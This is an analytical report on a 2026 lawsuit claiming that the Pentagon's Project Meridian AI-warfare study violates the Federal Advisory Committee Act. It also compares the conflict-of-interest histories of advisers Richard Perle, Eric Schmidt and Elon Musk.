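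## The lawsuit over advisory committee law

Watchdog groups cannot enforce the criminal conflict-of-interest law, so CREW, Public Citizen and POGO are challenging Project Meridian under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Congress passed FACA in 1972 to make agencies more open about the outsiders who advise them, and to stop one-sided groups from improperly influencing them. The three groups say Meridian is an advisory committee and that the Pentagon has broken nearly every rule for one. The Pentagon's best defense is probably that Meridian is a contractor's study, which FACA would not cover. The public facts favor the watchdogs on that point, but the groups could easily win too late to affect the report.

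### The case so far

CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued in the federal district court in Washington on 2 November 2026 (case number 1:26-cv-03856). They want the court to set aside Hegseth's memo, stop the project until it complies with FACA, and bar the Pentagon from accepting or acting on its recommendations in the meantime. POGO's Scott Amey told Federal News Network that the best result would be a slower project that obeys the law.

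FACA does not give private groups a right to sue, so the plaintiffs are also suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. That act covers only final decisions, and the Pentagon could argue that ordering a study is not one. Hegseth's memo probably still qualifies as a final decision because it started the project and set its deadline.

On 16 November the groups filed a motion for faster action. According to POGO's summary, they asked the court to cancel the memo, halt the work until the panel complies with FACA, and order the Pentagon to preserve all of the project's records and not rely on the recommendations. This is in effect a request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct while a lawsuit is pending. Canceling the memo is the most ambitious request, since judges usually set aside an agency's decision only at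 the end of a case. Preserving the records would be almost no burden on the Pentagon, which could agree to do it without an order.

The Washington court's rules normally give the government a week to oppose a request for a preliminary injunction, and plaintiffs can ask for a hearing within three weeks, in this case by 7 December. The government's formal answer to the complaint is due in early January at the earliest. The press has not reported a government response, a hearing or a ruling, though the court's files may contain documents that reporters have not covered.

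To get a preliminary injunction, the groups must show that they are likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. The judge must also weigh the public interest and the harm an injunction would do to the Pentagon. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's limits on the Navy's sonar training, giving great weight to officers' views of what the Navy needed. The Pentagon will probably cite that case, but delaying a study is less serious than interrupting training, and Hegseth chose the 120-day deadline himself.

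A similar request failed when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Judge Trevor McFadden recounts in *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020) that the court refused EPIC a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm. The Meridian plaintiffs have a somewhat better argument because the study ends on 28 January. If the panel's records came out in the summer, the public could not use them to comment before the panel gave its advice.

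### What FACA requires

FACA covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice. It exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Meridian would very probably not qualify for that exemption even if Musk and Luckey became special government employees, because they would serve temporarily while running their companies, and most of the other members also work in the private sector.

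The table sets FACA's main requirements beside the groups' allegations.

| Subject | What FACA requires | What the groups allege |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The agency head must consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees, and publish a finding that the committee is in the public interest | The Pentagon did not publicly justify creating the panel or announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal |
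| Charter | The agency must file a charter before the committee meets or acts | The panel began work without one |
| Meetings | The agency must give public notice and let the public attend, unless the agency head gives written reasons for closing a meeting | The panel met in private, and the Pentagon gave no written reasons |
| Records | The public can see minutes, drafts and working papers, apart from material that freedom of information law protects | The Pentagon has released none, and there is no sign that the project is keeping them |
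| Balance | Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee performs | Nineteen of the 21 members work in the private sector, and none speaks for critics of AI in war |
| Influence | The agency must have provisions to keep special interests, and the official who appoints the members, from improperly influencing the advice | Hegseth's memo contains no such provisions, and the Pentagon has taken no other steps |

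The allegations about the charter and public notices should be the easiest to prove. Those documents are meant to be public, so the Pentagon could produce them if they existed. In its 2025 complaint against DOGE, Public Citizen stressed that a committee may not meet or act until its charter is filed. If FACA applies to Meridian and there is no charter, the panel was breaking the law from its first day, whoever its members were.

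FACA also requires a designated federal officer, a government employee who approves each meeting and its agenda and can end the meeting. The plaintiffs in another DOGE case relied on this requirement, according to *Lentini v. Department of Government Efficiency*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database of court cases. Such an officer could be important at Meridian, with the authority to stop a discussion that turned from the future of air combat to a particular Anduril aircraft.

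The figure of 19 out of 21 does not by itself show that the panel is unbalanced, because FACA requires a balance of views and interests, and people in the private sector disagree with one another. The groups' stronger argument is that many of those members have money at stake and that no one on the panel represents the opposing view.

In another argument about improper influence, quoted by Federal News Network, the groups say members are "materially invested in staying in the DoD's good graces" because they want to keep receiving its money. An executive could therefore hesitate to tell Hegseth that one of his favorite ideas was bad. FACA also addresses this problem, because it protects a committee's independence from both the official who appoints it and outside interests.

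### Whether the panel belongs to the Pentagon or to MITRE

These requirements apply only if the Pentagon "established or utilized" the panel. The members of Congress who settled FACA's final text wrote in 1972 that it would not apply to organizations under contract to federal agencies. Agencies regularly hire consultants, and most agencies would struggle to do their work if every consultant needed a charter and a public meeting.

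In 1989 the Supreme Court read the word "utilized" narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*. A committee of the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, had rated candidates for federal judgeships for decades, and the Justice Department relied on its ratings. Public Citizen argued that the department was therefore utilizing an advisory committee. The Court disagreed, holding that Congress could not have meant to cover every private group whose advice an official sought. The word did cover panels formed for agencies by "quasi-public" organizations such as the National Academy of Sciences, but the bar association had created its committee privately and without federal money.

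The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in the Meridian case, has interpreted the law narrowly since then. An agency establishes a panel if it actually forms the panel. It utilizes a panel formed by someone else only if it has "actual management or control" of the panel, not just strong influence over it.

Two of the D.C. Circuit's cases involved contractors. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the Food and Drug Administration had hired a nonprofit federation of biology societies to study food safety, and the federation set up an expert panel. A trade publisher wanted access to the panel's meetings and papers, but the court ruled against it because the federation had picked the members and ran the panel. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the Environmental Protection Agency had hired a consulting firm to arrange an expert review of its work on benzene, a chemical that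 causes cancer. The agency had suggested possible reviewers, but the firm made the final choice, so the court again found that FACA did not apply.

The Pentagon can describe Meridian in much the same way. Hegseth called for a partner organization in the memo, Stanciuc reported. Like the biology federation, MITRE is a nonprofit, and one of its centers will write the final report, according to The Dispute Index. If MITRE also chose most of the 21 members, the Pentagon could argue that Hegseth's naming of the co-leads amounted only to a suggestion like the EPA's in *Byrd*.

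But Hegseth publicly announced the study's leaders, while the EPA had left the final choice to its contractor. The order of events also supports the plaintiffs. The panel met on 30 September and 1 October, according to Federal News Network, and MITRE did not announce its role until 2 October. MITRE may have agreed to the work earlier, but by the time it was publicly identified as the contractor, Meridian already had a name, a task, a deadline and three leaders, and its panel had met twice.

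Both sides can cite the memo's wording. Hegseth "commissioned" the project, a word that fits both hiring someone to do a study and setting up a commission. The watchdogs can also point to his list of participants, "top technologists, innovators, business leaders, policy makers, and national security experts", and to his request for "finalized findings and recommendations" by a fixed date. An agency ordering an ordinary study would be more likely to describe the work and let the contractor decide whom to consult.

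The claim that the Pentagon established the panel looks stronger than the claim that it utilizes the panel, because the plaintiffs can support the first with Hegseth's public acts. For the second, they would need evidence about the panel's daily work, such as who sets the agenda and whether Michael's staff can overrule the members. Michael's responsibility for the project does not prove control, since every government contract has an official overseeing it.

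The plaintiffs could also argue that MITRE's research centers are quasi-public, like the National Academy of Sciences. Federal agencies sponsor the centers, which gives them closer ties to the government than the biology federation had. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit held that FACA covered an Academy committee on the care of laboratory animals. Within a year Congress exempted the Academy's committees and gave them separate rules, but it did not exempt federally funded research centers. A judge might conclude that FACA still covers panels at those centers. That would extend the case law considerably, though, and the plaintiffs don't need this argument if they can show that Hegseth formed the panel.

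As a fallback, the Pentagon could argue that the panel advises MITRE, and only MITRE advises the Pentagon. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument about President Reagan's survey of government waste, usually called the Grace Commission. Task forces of business people had done the research and drafted proposals for an executive committee, which advised the president. The court held that FACA covered the executive committee but not the task forces.

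MITRE's authorship of the report supports this argument, but the co-leads' titles weaken it, because people who direct a study are hard to present as its research staff. The argument would be weaker still if MITRE relayed the panel's conclusions with little independent review.

The contract between the Pentagon and MITRE would probably settle many of these questions. It should have a date, and it may specify who chooses the panel's members, who can remove them and who approves the final text. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by filing the contract with the court, but if the contract gives those powers to Hegseth or Michael, the government would do better to rely on a different argument.

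The plaintiffs might have trouble getting such documents if the Pentagon resists. In June 2025, in a separate case over public records, the Supreme Court told lower courts to narrow the evidence that CREW could demand about DOGE. The Meridian plaintiffs may therefore have to rely largely on Hegseth's own words, which could be enough to avoid dismissal. In 2021, the D.C. Circuit revived a suit over three private associates of Trump who had advised the Department of Veterans Affairs without a formal committee. The Meridian plaintiffs cite that ruling in their complaint, but it concerned only whether the suit could continue, and they need stronger evidence to stop the study before trial.

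### Whether the groups have the right to sue

Plaintiffs in federal court must have standing, which means they have suffered a real injury that the court can remedy. *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* helps the watchdogs show standing. Public Citizen lost the case, but the Supreme Court agreed that an agency injures a group by refusing it information that FACA would make public.

In more recent decisions, the Supreme Court has asked plaintiffs to show that missing information has practical consequences for them. The three groups seem able to do so. CREW says it routinely uses advisory committee records in its research and publishes them. Public Citizen works on Pentagon spending and AI weapons, including what it sees as overestimates of Golden Dome's effectiveness. POGO has followed military purchasing since 1981, when it was called the Project on Military Procurement and exposed the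 Pentagon's $436 hammers.

POGO needs to show a different injury for its claim about balance, because publishing the panel's records would not add anyone to the panel. It says it has relevant expertise and a view that no member represents. The complaint cites the experience of William Hartung, a defense budget expert who has written three books on military contracting. Under GSA's rules, agencies are to consider people who are "directly affected, interested, and qualified" when they choose a committee's members, and POGO can reasonably claim to be all three.

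POGO also has a stronger claim to standing because it asked for a seat and got no reply, although it sent the letter only about a week before suing. Even if POGO won, a court would be very unlikely to put Hartung on the panel. It would more likely tell the Pentagon to balance the panel and let Hegseth pick the members.

### Whether judges can enforce balance

Congress didn't say what "fairly balanced" means, and some judges think the phrase is too vague for courts to apply. A D.C. Circuit panel split over this in 1989, when consumer advocates challenged a committee on foodborne bacteria with several members from the food industry. One judge thought the question was not for courts, and another thought courts could decide it but found the committee balanced enough. The third would have ruled for the advocates. The advocates lost, and the three opinions left the law unsettled.

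The Pentagon could also cite the Grace Commission case. Groups representing people who relied on federal food programs complained that the commission's members were nearly all business executives. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them because the commission's job was to apply business methods to government costs, and executives suited that job. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon could argue that a study of military technology needs people who build that technology.

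That comparison works only if Meridian's task is mainly technical, but deciding which weapons the military needs is partly a question of strategy and cost.

A more recent case is better for the watchdogs. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organization, sued over a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Judge John Bates, of the same Washington court, ruled that the commission had violated FACA, including its balance requirement, and halted its work weeks before its report was due. His decision does not bind the judge in the Meridian case, but the cases are similar. In both, a cabinet secretary or the attorney general oversaw a panel that was drawn largely from one side of a debate and was working behind closed doors toward a nearby deadline.

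Conservatives have used that ruling too. America First Legal (2023), a group founded by Stephen Miller, a close adviser to Trump, cited it in a suit against the Department of Homeland Security. The group and Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, said the department had set up a panel of intelligence experts that left out people like them. In 2024 the department settled and agreed to disband the panel. The settlement sets no precedent, but the suit makes it harder to dismiss POGO's argument as purely partisan.

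The claim about balance is the riskiest part of the Meridian case, but the groups can win without it. A missing charter or an unannounced meeting would violate FACA regardless of how a judge ruled on the membership's balance.

### How FACA treats secret material

FACA exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and the director of national intelligence can exempt some others. The law contains no general exemption for the Pentagon, which has run formal advisory boards on classified subjects for decades.

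An agency head can close all or part of a meeting that would reveal classified information if the decision is in writing and gives reasons. The agency must normally still announce the meeting in advance. It can also withhold classified papers, and judges seldom question an official's view that a document is secret. Even if the watchdogs won completely, Meridian's classified annex would therefore be very unlikely to become public.

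However, secrecy would not excuse a missing charter or an unbalanced panel. The Pentagon can balance a committee whose members all hold security clearances, and a charter for a secret study can describe its purpose in general terms. *EPIC v AI Commission* gives the watchdogs some support, because McFadden held that the AI commission, which worked largely on defense and intelligence, had to follow FACA. But Congress had created that commission, so McFadden did not have to decide whether it was really a contractor's project.

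Following the rules would probably delay Meridian by weeks or months. The Pentagon could write a charter and consult GSA fairly quickly, and GSA's rules normally require at least 15 days' notice of a meeting. Finding new members and checking their finances and clearances would take longer. If the court halted the study in December, Hegseth would probably not get his report by 28 January, but he could still get one in 2027.

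### How similar cases fared in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent precedent involves climate science. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers who doubted mainstream views on global warming, and they wrote a report for his department. The public learned of the group on 29 July, when the EPA cited its work in a proposal to repeal the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Earlier that month, one of the researchers had told a reporter that he was just an "unpaid person who's available to them if they need it," according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2025), an advocacy group that sued the government.

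The department dissolved the group soon after the suit began. It argued in court that FACA did not apply because the researchers had only exchanged facts or information with a federal official. Judge William Young, in Massachusetts, rejected that defense, and in January 2026 he found that the department had violated FACA.

The Pentagon would probably fail too if it argued that Meridian's members were only sharing information, since Hegseth asked for recommendations. But the climate case doesn't settle the dispute over MITRE, because Wright's department picked the researchers and worked with them without a research center in between. Young's ruling also isn't binding in Washington. It is most useful to the watchdogs as a sign that a judge will examine what a group actually did, and that an agency can't necessarily end a case by disbanding the group.

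Another Massachusetts judge, Brian Murphy, enforced the balance requirement in March 2026, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. Murphy found that Kennedy had probably violated the requirement and suspended most of the new appointments while the case continued. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the vaccine panel was an advisory committee, because everyone agreed it was. The hardest question in the Meridian case is whether the project is one.

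The suits over DOGE were less successful. Public Citizen and two other organizations sued on 20 January 2025, the day Trump created it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. Some of the facts resembled Meridian's. Trump had picked Musk and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy to lead DOGE and set a deadline for its recommendations. But Trump's order then placed DOGE inside the government, where federal employees staffed it, and it soon began helping to cancel contracts and cut jobs. The government could therefore argue that DOGE was neither a group of outsiders nor merely advisory. The Pentagon can't easily make either argument about Meridian, whose members mostly work elsewhere and can only advise.

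A related case shows how slow this kind of litigation can be. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued the Interior Department under FACA in March 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior*. A year later, the plaintiffs were still revising their claims, with an amended complaint that also named the EPA and the Federal Aviation Administration among the defendants (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026). At that pace, plaintiffs challenging Meridian would still be revising their claims about nine months after the project ended.

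The watchdogs' request to preserve records is more likely to succeed than their request to halt the study. In a suit by American Oversight, another watchdog group, a judge ordered DOGE to keep its records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*. The judge was concerned that DOGE's staff used messaging systems that don't keep messages, and that DOGE had refused to promise to preserve its records. That order rested on other laws, the Freedom of Information Act and the Presidential Records Act, but the same practical concern applies to Meridian. Many of its members are private executives who may discuss the study on their own phones, and a later ruling that the public can see their messages would be useless if they had already deleted them.

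### What a court could order after the report

The case could continue after MITRE delivers the report. In *Byrd*, the benzene panel had finished its work and the agency had handed over the documents before the D.C. Circuit ruled. The court still heard the case, partly because a ruling that the panel was unlawful could help Byrd challenge later decisions that relied on its work. The Meridian plaintiffs could similarly ask the court to declare that the Pentagon broke the law and to order the release of minutes, drafts and working papers. Those records might show whether Musk or Luckey had pressed for recommendations that favored his company.

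Stopping the Pentagon from using a finished report would be harder. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld an order that barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from using an unlawful panel's report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish. But in 1998 the D.C. Circuit treated such bans as a last resort and overturned an order that had barred the Energy Department from relying on a National Academy of Sciences report about fusion research for the nuclear weapons program.

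In the policing case, Bates eventually let the commission publish its report on the condition that it include a notice disclosing the violations. A similar notice on Meridian's report would leave the recommendations intact but give members of Congress a reason to question any budget request that cited them.

Even a complete ban would be difficult to enforce. Hegseth will have read the report, and Michael's staff may have followed the work for months. If the Air Force later asked for several hundred more autonomous aircraft, it could give its own reasons without mentioning Meridian, and a judge would have trouble determining where the idea came from. A ruling before 28 January would therefore help the watchdogs much more than the same ruling in the spring.

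## How earlier conflicts among government advisers were handled

Three earlier cases show how disclosure and recusal have worked for advisers with business interests. Richard Perle resigned as chair of a Pentagon policy board in 2003, Eric Schmidt of Google led a Pentagon technology board from 2016 to 2020, and Musk worked with DOGE in 2025. No known investigation found that any of them broke the conflict-of-interest laws. But only Perle is known to have been the subject of a published official inquiry, so the lack of a finding is weaker evidence that Schmidt and Musk complied.

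### Richard Perle and the Defense Policy Board

Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under President Reagan, became chairman of the Defense Policy Board in July 2001. The board is a chartered committee that gives the defense secretary outside advice on long-term policy. Its members were special government employees who met for two days each quarter. The Pentagon gave them a packet on the ethics rules when they joined and a briefing once a year.

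Perle also did private work for Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecommunications company that wanted the government to approve a sale to foreign buyers. The Pentagon had a seat on the committee that screens foreign takeovers for security risks, which had to review the sale. Global Crossing hired Perle for up to $725,000 to help win the Pentagon's approval, according to *Prince of Darkness* (Leopold, 2003).

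On 24 March 2003 Representative John Conyers, a senior House Democrat, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Perle resigned as chairman two days later but stayed on the board at the request of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. In his resignation letter, published in Scoop's *Perle Resigns as Chairman of the Defense Policy Board*, he said he had followed the rules and didn't want to distract Rumsfeld, who was then running the invasion of Iraq. He also promised not to accept any payment resulting from the sale.

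Like Perle, other board members had ties to the industry. The Nation's *Richard Perle's Corporate Adventures* cites a Center for Public Integrity study that found nine of the board's 30 members had links to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over two years.

Investigators interviewed Perle and six other board members and read summaries of meetings held under his chairmanship, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest and Misuse of Public Office* (2003). They found no sign that the board had discussed particular matters involving Global Crossing or the other companies in the complaints. Perle therefore could not have broken section 208, which covers only particular matters.

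Two related laws, which restrict employees from representing private clients before the government, came closer to applying. The inspector general thought Perle had arguably represented Global Crossing and the satellite company Loral in matters pending before the government. But for matters an adviser had not worked on officially, the laws applied only to those who served more than 60 days in a year, and Perle served only eight. Someone who advised the Pentagon most days for three months could have broken the law by doing the same thing.

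The most awkward evidence was an affidavit that Perle signed for Global Crossing's bankruptcy case. It cited his chairmanship as a source of "intimate knowledge of national defense and security issues." This appeared to break the rule against using public office for private gain. Several witnesses supported Perle's account that he had objected to the wording and signed a second version only after someone wrongly told him the wording had been removed. The inspector general called him careless but considered the lapse minor, because nobody had submitted the affidavit to the court and Global Crossing had never employed or paid him.

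In November 2003 the inspector general concluded that the evidence did not substantiate the allegations, and made no recommendations. Rumsfeld said the report confirmed "the integrity of the Defense Policy Board and Mr. Perle's participation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Clears Pentagon Advisor*. This went somewhat further than the findings, which depended partly on how little the rules required of someone who gave broad advice for eight days a year. The inspector general also found that Perle had not created an appearance of conflict, but judged this as a person who knew the rules and the board's purpose would, and a newspaper reader in 2003 might well have disagreed.

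### Eric Schmidt and the Defense Innovation Board

Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring Silicon Valley's ideas into the Pentagon. He chose Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to lead it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the board would have 12 members and stay out of military operations. Schmidt chaired it until 2020, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in 2021.

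The Pentagon makes its committee members special government employees. They must sign a statement recusing themselves from particular matters that could affect the interests they have disclosed, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2022). Schmidt's interests included $5.3 billion of Alphabet shares that he still held in May 2020, according to *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’*, a New York Times profile. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, also invested in companies that sold to the government.

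As chairman, Schmidt saw a great deal of the military. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019) describes his 2016 visit to a drone base in Nevada, where he watched dozens of people monitoring video feeds. One visitor remarked that software could do most of that work better. Jim Mattis, defense secretary from 2017, let the board's members go anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. The Pentagon denied that Mattis had given Schmidt more freedom than Carter had, and Mattis's former press secretary said the members needed full access to do their job.

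Roma Laster, a Pentagon employee, was responsible for making sure the board followed ethics rules. In one memo she recorded that Schmidt had asked which company provided cloud computing for a project. When told it was Amazon, he asked whether officials had considered other companies. Laster noted this as a concern because Google was a competitor.

Laster later asked how to apply Mattis's travel policy without giving some companies an unfair advantage. According to a grievance she filed, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, and she was ordered never to speak to Schmidt again. The Pentagon removed her from the board in November 2017 and denied her grievance. A former official told Bandler and colleagues that she lost the post for insisting on the rules, while a supporter of the technology companies saw the clash as bureaucrats trying to slow down progress. Nobody contests her removal,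 but her account of the threat is one side of a workplace dispute.

Laster had been more successful in August 2017, when Mattis was about to swear in Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, as a board member. She warned that Bezos had not completed a background check, and officials canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. (Amazon said it had been told that Bezos didn't need a clearance.) Laster kept Bezos off the board, but he still met Mattis that day, and Amazon's executives gave Mattis a sales pitch for cloud computing.

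The public learned little from Schmidt's disclosures. EPIC, the privacy group that sued the AI commission, says that he filed a 38-page financial disclosure for his work there and that the government withheld every page. He told the government about his investment in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI, but reporters did not connect it to his advisory work until October 2022. CNBC's investigation that month, which Newsio (2022) republished, found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics then at POGO, told CNBC that the investment was "absolutely a conflict of interest" but "technically legal".

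Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards in January 2021 for a general review, after Schmidt had left the innovation board. Nearly two years later, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Austin to ask whether Schmidt had received an ethics waiver and whether anyone had told him to recuse himself or sell his stake in Beacon. The safeguards may have worked better than critics assumed, but the Pentagon had not published enough for even a senator who oversaw it to judge whether they had.

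### Musk as a special government employee in 2025

On 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump created DOGE, the White House acknowledged that Musk was a special government employee, but it was less clear about his job. In a court filing on 17 February, it said that Musk neither ran DOGE nor worked for it (Botros, 2025, *Elon Musk isn’t in charge of DOGE*). On 25 February, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said he was "overseeing" DOGE but was not its administrator (Cooney, 2025, *White House refuses to 'reveal' DOGE administrator during briefing*). In March, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. These changing descriptions made it harder for outsiders to know which decisions Musk took part in, and so which ones required recusal.

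Musk did not have to sell his companies but was supposed to recuse himself when necessary (Michigan Public, 2025). Leavitt promised that if Musk came across a conflict in the contracts DOGE was reviewing, he would "excuse himself from those contracts" (Associated Press, 2025). The White House left him to identify the conflicts, according to Pringle (2025).

Leavitt also said that special government employees were completing their paperwork and receiving ethics briefings, according to NBC News' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk*. If so, Musk had some official guidance, but the public could not check it because his status could allow him to keep his finances private (Rogelberg, 2025, *White House confirms Elon Musk is a 'special government employee'*).

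The day before Musk visited the Pentagon on 21 March 2025, The New York Times reported that officials would brief him on a top-secret plan for a possible war with China. The Wall Street Journal described the plan as one of several topics, according to Axios' *Elon Musk visits Pentagon after bombshell reports*. It added that the meeting could give Musk military secrets that his business competitors couldn't see. Trump called the story "completely untrue" and said China would not come up. Hegseth said the meeting would be informal and about innovation and efficiency.

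Trump's denial was too broad. *Elon Musk's Pentagon visit sparks more questions about his access* (Myre, 2025) reports that Pentagon officials told NPR the planned briefing would focus on China but contain only unclassified information. A US official said it was due to take place in "the tank", a secure room that the Joint Chiefs use, with the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific joining remotely. Musk met Hegseth in Hegseth's office instead, and Myre could not establish whether the news stories had caused the change. The reporting shows that officials planned a briefing about China, but it does not show that Musk saw a secret war plan.

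In a February letter, Warren and Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, also questioned Troy Meink, Trump's nominee for Air Force secretary, about SpaceX's contracts (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). They cited a Reuters report that, as a senior official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, Meink had arranged a multibillion-dollar satellite contract in a way that favored SpaceX. Even if the report was right, this happened before Musk had a government job, so it is evidence about SpaceX's influence in general, not about DOGE.

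In their April letter, House Oversight Democrats asked the Pentagon for a list of every Pentagon matter involving Musk's businesses, and for the steps it was taking to keep him from information that would help his companies against competitors. They also noted that the Pentagon's inspector general had reportedly begun reviewing whether Musk and SpaceX were properly reporting his meetings with foreign leaders. Trump had since fired the inspector general, whose office had conducted the investigation that Perle's case depended on.

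Musk left his post in May 2025. Employees of his companies were still working in federal agencies that November, according to *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew* (Asher-Schapiro, Bing and colleagues, 2025). A promise by Musk to recuse himself would not by itself have covered them. No public investigation is known to have found that he took part in a decision on a SpaceX contract. The White House has not published a list of decisions he stayed out of, so outsiders cannot tell whether he kept the promise.

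### How the cases compare with Meridian

| Adviser | Known legal status | Financial disclosure | Charter and records | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perle | Special government employee | Normally to the Pentagon, in confidence | Charter, with meeting summaries that investigators could read | Chairman of a board of about 30 |
| Schmidt, on the innovation board | Special government employee | To the government, with little made public | Set up under FACA, but many visits and meetings were private | Chairman of a board planned for 12 |
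| Musk in 2025 | Special government employee, though the White House gave changing accounts of his job | Not public | No advisory committee charter, which led to lawsuits | "Overseeing" DOGE, according to the White House |
| Musk and Luckey at Meridian | Not disclosed | Not public | No charter or public records, according to the plaintiffs | Two of three co-leads on a panel of 21 |

Meridian compares worst with the earlier cases on disclosure of its leaders' legal status. In those cases, the government made public the legal status of Perle, Schmidt and Musk, even when it disclosed little else. The Pentagon did not answer when McQue and Bowman asked about Musk's and Luckey's status a week into the Meridian study. The Pentagon may have decided their status privately, and the two men may have filed full disclosures.

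All three earlier advisers led or appeared to lead the work, so their cases offer little evidence about how safeguards work for ordinary members. Leaders' roles can also differ. Perle coordinated the board's topics but told investigators that his main job was to make sure every member was heard. If Musk and Luckey see their job at Meridian the same way, they will have less influence than their title suggests.

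Perle's case shows how an inspector general might investigate Meridian, but it is a poor guide to the result. His board discussed broad policy, while Hegseth has asked Meridian to identify weapons and propose ways to field them. Some of Meridian's recommendations are therefore much more likely to count as particular matters. Also, Global Crossing wanted approval for a sale, whereas SpaceX and Anduril want the Pentagon to buy their products. An investigator would need records of what the panel discussed, and CREW, Public Citizen and POGO allege there is no sign Meridian is keeping them.

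Schmidt's role was closer to Musk's and Luckey's, since he led a group of outsiders advising on technology that his own companies sold. Safra Catz of Oracle, who served on the AI commission with him, is now on Meridian's panel. But Schmidt chaired the innovation board for about four years, while Meridian is due to last four months, which leaves much less time for base visits and private meetings. Schmidt had also stopped running Google in 2011, while Musk still runs SpaceX. MITRE is writing Meridian's report, which might make it harder for the co-leads to turn their own views into official advice.

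Musk's work in 2025 involved the same company and department as Meridian, but his powers were very different. DOGE helped to cancel contracts and cut jobs, while Meridian can only make recommendations. The concern that Musk could directly order something that helped SpaceX therefore applies much less now. The concern about what he might learn applies at least as strongly, because the panel's whole purpose is to study future wars. Musk's record also can't be used to predict how Luckey will behave.

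### Contracts that came after the advice

Critics of all three men pointed to money that their companies or clients won or might win. Schmidt's and Musk's companies received government contracts during or after their service, but no public evidence shows that an adviser's work caused an award. Showing that would require evidence that the adviser influenced a decision and that the company would probably have lost without that influence.

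Google's work on Project Maven is the most suggestive example. Just over a year after Schmidt watched people monitor drone video in Nevada, Google won a $17 million subcontract to help software identify drone targets, work that closely matched what he had seen. But a person close to the innovation board told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt did not know about Google's involvement, and no public document shows that he discussed it with the company. Google was also an obvious candidate because it was already a leader in image recognition.

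Warren's letter lists awards to companies that Schmidt's venture firm had invested in. The Air Force chose one of them, Rebellion Defense, to receive up to $950 million in contracts. That figure was a ceiling, like the $20 billion in Anduril's Army contract, so it does not show how much Rebellion earned. Another, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency while Schmidt chaired the AI commission. The timing was a good reason to ask whether he had recused himself, but Warren did not show that he had helped either company win contracts.

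The evidence that Schmidt's advice affected budgets is stronger. The AI commission recommended doubling federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and a Senate defense bill later included $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations. The bill connects the advice to proposed spending, but not to any of Schmidt's companies. A Pentagon budget request that cites Meridian could create a similar connection, but investigators would still have to trace the money to SpaceX or Anduril.

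SpaceX's largest award during Musk's time in government came on 4 April 2025, when the Space Force gave it $5.9 billion of launch work through 2029. House Oversight Democrats listed the award among his conflicts of interest four days later. It was part of a $13.5 billion set of awards that also went to two of SpaceX's main competitors, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin. SpaceX's share was about 44%, which is unsurprising for the country's dominant launch company. The size of the award made recusal important, but it is weak evidence that Musk influenced the decision.

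### Whether disclosure and recusal are enough

Perle's case gives the most support to the claim that disclosure and recusal suffice, although he never had to recuse himself. An independent inspector general investigated using the board's own records and explained why his conduct was legal. Perle told the investigators that recusal was the right way to combine outside expertise with honest government. If an issue affects a member's interests, he said, "you don't involve yourself in a recommendation". The inspector general found that no such issue had come before the board, so it is unknown whether Perle would have stepped aside or whether that would have been enough.

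Recusal also depends on people admitting a conflict in time. Bandler and colleagues describe a Pentagon employee, Deap Ubhi, who worked on plans for a $10 billion cloud contract while discussing a job with Amazon, the favorite to win it. He recused himself six days after receiving a formal offer and gave a false reason. Emails and other records eventually helped expose him. A contracting officer found enough evidence of a violation to refer him to the inspector general, but concluded that he had not corrupted the competition.

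Schmidt's case supports the claim that disclosure and recusal are not enough, at least when the adviser is more powerful than the person enforcing the rules. Laster had formal authority to police the board, but she lost her post after challenging its chairman. MITRE would be in a similar position if it tried to restrain co-leads whom Hegseth chose himself. Musk's case suggests that a promise of recusal does little to reassure the public if the adviser identifies his own conflicts and nobody publishes the results.

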